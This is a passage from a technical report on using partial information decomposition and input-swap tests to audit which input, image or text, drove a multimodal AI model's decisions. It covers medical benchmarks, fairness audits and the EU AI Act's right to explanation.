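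I_± has a similar problem in the earlier example, where a film determines the target and a note is an unrelated coin flip. It offsets the note's −1 bit by adding a bit that needs both sources, and Finn and Lizier concede that calling this added bit synergy would be "dubious". Lyu and colleagues object that I_± gives negative redundancy in one of their examples, which they consider a violation of a basic requirement. Their objection is stronger for averages than for single cases, because average mutual information is never negative and BROJA shows that it can be split between two sources without negative components.

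### Estimates for images, sound and text

Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, apply I_± to real inputs. Their estimator, LSMI, works as follows:

1. It uses three classifiers that predict the correct label from the first input, the second input and both. Their probabilities give the pointwise mutual informations.
2. It fits a density model to each input's features to estimate h(x), which measures how rare the input is.
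3. It subtracts i(x;y) from h(x) to get h(x|y), the misleading part.
4. It takes the smaller h(x) and the smaller h(x|y) across the two inputs. The difference between them is the redundancy.
5. It calculates the other components from the three equations for that case.

LSMI is fast because it avoids BATCH's search for a joint distribution. On Food-101, a set of photographs and texts about 101 dishes, it took 504 seconds, compared with 59,680 for BATCH.

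The components describe the information the inputs carry about the correct label, not why a model gave its answer. They also depend on how well the classifiers estimate the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues compared networks that combined the images and sound of video clips at different stages. All gave a total of about 3.42 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), but synergy was 1.45 nats with the earliest combination and 0.18 with the latest. The components therefore depend on the network as well as the data.

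In a test on an "or" gate with a little noise added to the inputs, LSMI estimated 0.215 nats of redundancy and 0.345 of synergy, close to the correct BROJA values of 0.215 and 0.347. But LSMI uses a different definition, I_±, which gives about 0.39 nats of redundancy, −0.17 unique to each input and 0.52 of synergy for a gate without noise. Closely matching BROJA therefore doesn't confirm that LSMI estimates its own definition correctly.

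The noise may explain the match. It makes some readings rarer than others for reasons unrelated to the label. If these differences in rarity determine which input has the smaller values in step 4, the redundancy in each case is the pointwise information of an input picked at random. Those values would average 0.216 nats, as BROJA requires, but each one would be arbitrary.

Changing the units of the features can have the same effect. Multiplying all the film's features by a large number spreads them out, so every film counts as rarer. The note then supplies both of the smaller values in step 4, so redundancy equals the note's information. Finn and Lizier defined I_± for discrete variables and recommended more theoretical work before extending it to continuous ones. *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions* (2021) notes that h(x) is never negative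 for discrete sources. LSMI's reasoning relies on this guarantee, which densities don't provide.

Comparisons with human judgement are more encouraging. On Food-101, LSMI's estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.98 for redundancy and 0.95 for the text's unique information. The results for the video clips are still only averages for each category. Redundancy was highest for playing the organ or the bagpipes, information unique to the image for actions such as shovelling snow, and information unique to the sound for blowing one's nose.

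Yang and colleagues also report LSMI's results for single cases. For a sandwich that both the photograph and the text describe, LSMI gives 4.6 nats of redundancy, which is all the information needed to choose among 101 equally common dishes. For a case with a missing photograph, it gives 6.1 nats unique to the text and −1.5 nats of redundancy. This correctly identifies the text as the useful input, but the text provides only 4.6 nats in total, because the other 1.5 nats offset the negative redundancy. That negative value suggests that both inputs were misleading, although the text was not.

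Negative redundancy makes more sense in the test with wrong labels. Replacing one case's correct label with a wrong one lowered its redundancy from 4.6 to −13.7 nats, because both inputs still pointed to the original label. But the size of the drop means little, because the total of −13.806 nats corresponds to a predicted probability of one in 100 million for the new label, which is probably a lower limit set in the software.

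### Scores for choosing training examples

Fang and colleagues obtained scores for single examples by keeping the terms that BATCH normally averages. They describe these scores as "not axiomatic pointwise PID atoms" and used them only to rank training examples. An example's scores depend on which other examples are in its minibatch, so they averaged the scores over 50 random minibatches. The scores also depend on whether the calculation starts from the image or the text, although the two versions rank examples similarly by synergy (correlation 0.87). Fang and colleagues set negative scores to zero before using them.

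The scores average over the possible answers instead of using the one that occurred. For the patient whose note alone is positive, this kind of average gives the note 0.208 bits about the alarm instead of −0.585. The average shows that the note was informative, but not that it made the actual answer less likely.

Fang and colleagues used the scores to weight examples when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They tripled the weight of examples where the model was more certain with both inputs than with either alone, but where synergy and text-unique information had small shares. They halved the weight of examples with the largest shares of text-unique information. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

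| Test | Equal weights | Weights from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 89.1 | 90.2 |
| MMStar | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| POPE | 87.2 | 88.5 |
| MMMU | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| PMC-VQA | 53.0 | 52.7 |

Part of the gain might come from favouring examples where the image matters. Choosing examples by the effect of removing an input raised accuracy on MMStar to 63.0%, and the scores added a further 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4). None of the comparison methods used the gain in certainty alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the decomposition contributed.

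The method failed on Gemma3-12B, which relies heavily on text. Compared with equal weights, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.3% on MMStar and from 59.3% to 54.1% on MMMU, and synergy barely changed. Fang and colleagues suggest that the method can strengthen a model's existing use of both inputs but may not be able to create it.

### When removing either input changes nothing

The gain in certainty is zero if neither input affects the answer, but also if either input alone is enough to make the model certain. Removing one input at a time can't distinguish these situations either. Suppose a film and a note both show fluid, and a model answers yes. An auditor removes the film, then restores it and removes the note, and the answer stays the same both times. The model may answer yes for everyone, or it may need evidence from only one input. If it needs only one, the decision is overdetermined, because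 each input was enough without the other.

Running the model with neither input tells these apart:

| How the model works | Both inputs | Film only | Note only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input matters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Either input suffices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only the film matters | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Both inputs are needed | Yes | No | No | No |

An auditor who skipped the last column might conclude that an overdetermined decision did not depend on the patient's records. But the choice of replacement matters most in that column, because no real input remains. A model that answers yes to blank inputs by default would appear not to use the film or the note. A safer test is to replace both with real ones that show no fluid and see whether the answer changes to no.

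Even all four runs can't show which input the model used. Suppose one model uses the note only if the film is missing. It gives the same four answers as a model that answers yes if either input indicates fluid. The auditor can distinguish them by replacing the film with one that shows no fluid and leaving the note unchanged. The first model then answers no, while the second still answers yes.

Redundant information doesn't prove that a decision is overdetermined. Hourican and colleagues suggest that changing one of two redundant symptoms would have little effect because the other still conveys the information, but they stress that this interpretation relies on strong causal assumptions. The interpretation is wrong for the earlier model that copies the film and ignores a note that always agrees with it. All three pointwise measures give one bit of redundancy for every patient, but replacing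 a positive film with a negative one changes the model's answer.

### The choice of reference population

Pointwise components describe one patient but are calculated from population probabilities. For a patient whose film and note are both positive, the next table shows the information about the alarm in three populations.

| Population | Film alone | Note alone | Both | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
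| Each positive for half, independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Each positive for half, always in agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each positive for a tenth, independently | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |

The patient, the model and the output are the same in every row. When the findings always agree, all three pointwise measures give one bit of redundancy and nothing else, but when the findings are independent, I_ccs gives no redundancy. When positive findings are rare, the same alarm is more surprising, so the film and the note each give more than three times as much information about it.

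Replacing either finding with a negative one silences the alarm in all three populations. If the auditor instead draws the replacement at random from each population, the alarm still sounds half the time in the first two and a tenth of the time in the third. The film would therefore appear more important at a clinic where positive films are rare than at a specialist hospital where half are positive.

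## What can an auditor conclude about which input drove a decision?

An auditor who asks which input drove a decision may be asking about a system, a benchmark, a group of people or a single patient. Most of these questions have a more direct test than a partial information decomposition (PID).

| Audit question | Most direct test | What a PID can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system use the image at all? | Swap images while keeping the text fixed | Very little |
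| Does it rely on shortcuts in the text? | Remove the image, then edit the suspected cues | Whether the image carries the same information as the text |
| Does a sensitive attribute enter through one input? | Change the attribute in one input at a time | Which inputs reveal the attribute |
| Which input decided this person's case? | Replace each input in that person's records, then both | Nothing reliable |

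### Does the system use the image?

Lotfinia and colleagues swapped radiographs for others with either the same label or the opposite one. A system that follows what the image shows should change its correct answers more often when the new label is opposite. The difference was 23 to 42 percentage points for four of their systems, but only 1.4 points for Mistral-Small-4-119B, which changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when it didn't.

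A partial information decomposition (PID) could mislead an auditor about Mistral. When the target is the model's output, the image provides information beyond the text, because swapping the image changes some answers. Only the comparison between labels shows that these changes are almost unrelated to the finding in question.

Removing the image is also harder to interpret than swapping it. When a photograph of a cat replaced every radiograph, the multimodal systems that use the image answered no to every question about a finding or declined to answer. They still kept 25 to 41% of their correct answers, because the right answer to those questions was no.

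### Medical questions that models answer without the image

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on six sets of multiple-choice medical questions with images. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options.

Proprietary models have this problem too. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) selected questions whose text gave no clue to the answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 62 to 67% with the images, and still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing when the images were removed. Possible reasons include memorised questions and a tendency to choose common diagnoses. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) gives examples from two older radiology benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. When asked which disease the right lung shows, a model can answer pneumonia regardless of the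 image, because pneumonia is a frequent label.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that, for every model and benchmark tested, frontier models' accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy they gained from having them. This may be less serious than it sounds, because accuracy without images includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that guessed without images would score about 25%. If it scored 45% with images, its gain would be 20 points, which is still less than its score from guessing.

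Training may make the problem worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning on text alone can match or outperform training on images and text, even on vision-language benchmarks. The paper tests whether medical training can raise accuracy while making answers less dependent on the image.

In Wang and colleagues' results, adding the image raises the score 8.7 points above what the text achieves alone. This may understate the image's contribution, since the image by itself might support some of the answers the text already gets right. Checking this requires a run with the image but not the question. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* includes such a run among its four conditions and, unlike the noise test described earlier, keeps the answer options in all of them. But the options can themselves be a shortcut. On one dataset, a predictor that saw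 only the options and the dataset's name scored 57.8%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

A decomposition can distinguish between benchmarks that give the same result on a text-only test. Suppose that on two benchmarks the text gives 0.5 bits about the correct answer, and the text and image together give 0.9. On the first, the image alone also gives 0.9 bits. Under every non-negative measure, 0.5 bits are then redundant and none are unique to the text, so a model could get all the information it needs from the image. On the second, the image alone gives nothing, so the 0.5 bits are unique to the text and the other 0.4 are synergy.

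Neither method identifies the words responsible. To find them, Wang and colleagues edited the questions. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Removing this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unchanged wrong options 2.9 points less often, so the edits didn't simply make the questions harder.

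They also built a 1,000-question benchmark with fewer shortcuts, on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%. Random guessing would score higher, so the selection probably favoured questions that the tested models get wrong without the image. Other models may be able to answer more of the questions from the text alone.

### A worked audit

In this example with invented figures, a hospital model receives an image and a note for each patient and flags 31.6% of patients for urgent review. The entropy of its output is 0.90 bits. Because the model always gives the same output for the same inputs, the image and note together provide all 0.90 bits. The auditor estimates that the image alone provides 0.30 bits and the note alone provides 0.50.

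The co-information is 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.10 bits. From the bounds derived earlier, the components must lie in these ranges:

| Component | Bits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 33% |
| Unique to image | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 33% |
| Unique to text | 0.20 to 0.50 | 22 to 56% |
| Synergistic | 0.10 to 0.40 | 11 to 44% |

Changing the value of one component changes the others. If redundancy is 0.30 bits, then synergy is 0.40 bits, the text has 0.20 bits of unique information and the image has none. The lowest possible values of the four components add up to only 0.30 of the 0.90 bits, so the other two thirds of the information can't be assigned to a component without choosing a measure.

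The auditor could write any of these sentences without naming a measure, as long as the components can't be negative:

- "Once the text is known, the image provides another 0.40 bits about the model's output."
- "The text provides at least 0.20 bits that the image does not."
- "At least 0.10 bits are available only from the image and the text together."
- "Synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.10 bits."

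These sentences need a named measure:

- "The image and the text provide some of the same information."
- "The image has unique information."
- "Synergy is the largest component."

The second statement is easy to confuse with the claim that the image provides another 0.40 bits. Those 0.40 bits are the sum of the image's unique information and the synergy, and could all be synergy. The third statement is true only if redundancy is above 0.20 bits. Below that, the largest component is the text's unique information.

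No measure would support "the text caused this patient's flag", because the figures describe an average over patients and don't come from an intervention.

Estimation errors can also reduce the claims an auditor can make. If each of the three mutual informations could be wrong by 0.05 bits, the co-information could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.05, and the auditor could no longer claim any synergy. The text would still have at least 0.10 bits of unique information.

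Estimating probabilities by counting also biases the result towards synergy. Van Santen and colleagues give the bias of the co-information as −(L − 1)³ / (2N ln 2) bits for three variables with L levels each and N cases. With ten levels and 5,000 cases, this is −0.105 bits, enough to produce all the net synergy in the example.

### Four levels of claim

Van Santen and colleagues sort claims into four levels, each requiring more than the one before. The example sentences all use the same invented audit.

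| Level | What the claim requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The three mutual informations | "There are 0.10 bits of net synergy." |
| 1 | A named redundancy measure | "Under BROJA, redundancy is 0.22 bits." |
| 2 | A test of a statistical model | "The three pairwise relationships do not explain the data." |
| 3 | Assumptions about causes, and a scale | "The model's response to the image depends on the text." |

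At level 2, the auditor fits the most random distribution that keeps all three pairwise relationships, then uses a standard likelihood-ratio test to check whether the data depart from it. Van Santen and colleagues call this departure "triadic synergy". In simulations of 2,000 cases each, the test gave false alarms in 3.5 to 7% of runs for three models without triadic synergy, close to the intended 5%.

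A negative result at level 2 doesn't mean the model can do without one of its inputs. For example, the earlier alarm has no triadic synergy, even though it goes off only when both the film and the note are positive. A positive result can also be misleading with images and text, because the auditor would first have to sort them into clusters. Van Santen and colleagues warn that sorting continuous data into categories can create a three-way relationship.

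An auditor doesn't have to work through the levels in order. For example, swapping the image can support a claim that the model responds to it, even if the auditor hasn't estimated any information in bits.

### What an audit report should state

For two sources, Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the co-information, the part of it that pairwise relationships explain, the result of the level 2 test and the width of the range that non-negative measures allow. A reader also needs to know what the auditor measured. The invented audit might include these entries:

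| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | The film and the note as the model receives them, not its later internal vectors |
| Target | The model's output, not the correct diagnosis |
| Population | 5,000 consecutive emergency patients at one hospital, including wrong outputs |
| Removal | A real film or note from another random patient |
| Measure | BROJA: 0.22 redundant, 0.08 unique to image, 0.28 unique to text, 0.32 synergistic |
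| Estimator error | Up to 0.02 bits in each mutual information |
| Second measure | Hi-Fi: 0 redundant, 0.30 unique to image, 0.50 unique to text, 0.10 synergistic |
| Intervention | Image swaps with the note held fixed |

The second measure should be one that could give a different result. MMI often equals BROJA when the variables have only two values, so a match between them would be weak support. Hi-Fi is a better check on BROJA's synergy because it gives the lowest possible value.

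The auditor should also decide in advance which intervention result would refute the claim. The claim that the model responds to findings in the film fails if swaps change the output equally often whether or not the finding changes. Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their rule for classifying systems before running the opposite-label swap, so they couldn't adjust the rule to suit the results.

### How a developer could choose a flattering measure

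Because there is no consensus on a redundancy measure, as Liardi and colleagues found, a developer can defend several as reasonable. In the worked audit, the same three mutual informations would support four different advertisements:

| Desired claim | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| The model combines its inputs | MMI | 44% synergy |
| The image makes its own contribution | Hi-Fi | 33% unique to image |
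| Either input can back up the other | MMI | 33% redundancy |
| The inputs do not duplicate each other | Hi-Fi | 0% redundancy |

The percentages are all correct, even though the last two claims contradict each other. The claim about a backup also goes beyond its figure, because redundant information doesn't show what the model does when an input is missing.

Other choices can also affect the result. In Swift and colleagues' glioma study, replacing missing inputs with zeros quadrupled the measured interaction, and they advise checking high scores elsewhere for the same problem. The choice of questions can matter even more. In Lotfinia and colleagues' audit, the medical model that received no image scored 91.8% on a set where every finding was present and 46.4% on a set where some findings were present and others absent.

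A simple safeguard is to report the value least favourable to the claim. Van Santen and colleagues point out that which measure gives this value depends on the claim. Hi-Fi is the cautious choice for redundancy or synergy, and MMI for unique information. By this rule, the developer in the example could claim 0.10 bits of synergy but no redundancy and no information unique to the image.

### Tracing a sensitive attribute

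In a fairness audit, the target can be a sensitive attribute such as race or sex instead of the model's output. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) gives the example of zip code and county, which may provide redundant information about race. Shopping preferences may provide information about gender that an address doesn't.

For a model that takes a film and a note as inputs, such a decomposition can show whether deleting the attribute from the note would be enough to keep the model from using it. If the film also reveals the attribute, the model could still use it. But the decomposition can't show that the model does use it. To show that, an auditor has to change the attribute in one input and check whether the output changes.

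PID can also help separate permitted from forbidden influence. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) considers decisions where certain critical features are legitimate to use, so group differences arising from them may be exempt. In a simple version, the sources are the model's output and the permitted feature, and the target is the sensitive attribute. Redundant information counts as exempt because the permitted feature also carries it, while information unique to the output counts as non-exempt.

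Suppose severe illness affects 70% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size, and severity is the permitted feature. One model flags exactly the severe patients. Its output gives 0.12 bits of information about group membership, and every non-negative measure correctly counts all of it as redundant.

A second model ignores severity and flags patients by postcode. It also flags 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, but within each group its flags are unrelated to severity. The disparity is again 0.12 bits, and none of it comes from the permitted feature. Yet under BROJA, no information is unique to the output, because the flags and severity relate to group membership in the same way. The definition of unique information in *A Unified View* has the Blackwell property, so an auditor using it would also clear this model. Hi-Fi would assign 0.10 bits to the forbidden route.

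Conditional mutual information, an earlier proposal noted in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, also flags the second model. Once severity is known, it is 0.10 bits for that model and 0 for the first. But it includes synergy, which can cause false alarms. Suppose the permitted feature is a score that depends on both sex and age, and a model uses only age, which is unrelated to sex. The model's output alone gives no information about sex, but it does once the score is known. The more reliable test is to change the postcode while keeping severity fixed, and then change severity while keeping the postcode fixed.

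These audits need records of the sensitive attribute, which may be hard to obtain lawfully. A 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act made this easier. It lets providers and deployers of all AI systems use sensitive personal data if they have no other way to find and correct bias, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. FPF notes that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

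### What explanation does the law require?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. According to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

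Annex III includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. A model that diagnoses disease from X-rays would normally be high-risk as a regulated medical product under Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't mention. The right to an explanation may therefore not cover the hospital model in the worked audit.

The starting date is also not entirely clear. Article 86 falls under the Act's general date of application, which was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed the classification rules and main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Under the regulation, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if the design changes significantly from then on, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

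If this is read literally, almost nobody can rely on Article 86 in December 2026, because every system now in use predates December 2027. The opposite reading is that the right already applies, because legislators postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but did not change Article 86. Both readings are inferences from the dates, and a court might have to choose between them.

An organisation can explain the main elements of a decision even when the inputs work only in combination. Suppose a recruitment system rejects an applicant because the employment dates in a CV conflict with those in an interview transcript. Neither document would disqualify the applicant by itself. The main element is the conflict, and a useful explanation would give both sets of dates. Shapley values would assign each document 50% of the credit, which would be much less useful to the applicant.

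The law firm Steptoe writes in *EU AI Act Decoded* that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it must let them challenge decisions effectively. The difference between joint and overdetermined decisions matters for such a challenge. The applicant could overturn the rejection by showing that either set of dates was wrong. If the system had instead found two separate grounds for rejection, each sufficient, the applicant would have to refute both. If the explanation mentioned only one, the applicant would correct that record and still be rejected.

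Swift and colleagues suggest that their interaction score is suitable for documentation under the AI Act. They argue that if a model is additive, separate explanations for each input remain valid. The score could help describe how a system generally works, as long as the documentation states how the auditor replaced missing inputs. But a low average interaction doesn't guarantee that the inputs acted separately in the case of a person asking for an explanation, so the organisation would still have to test the system on that person's records.
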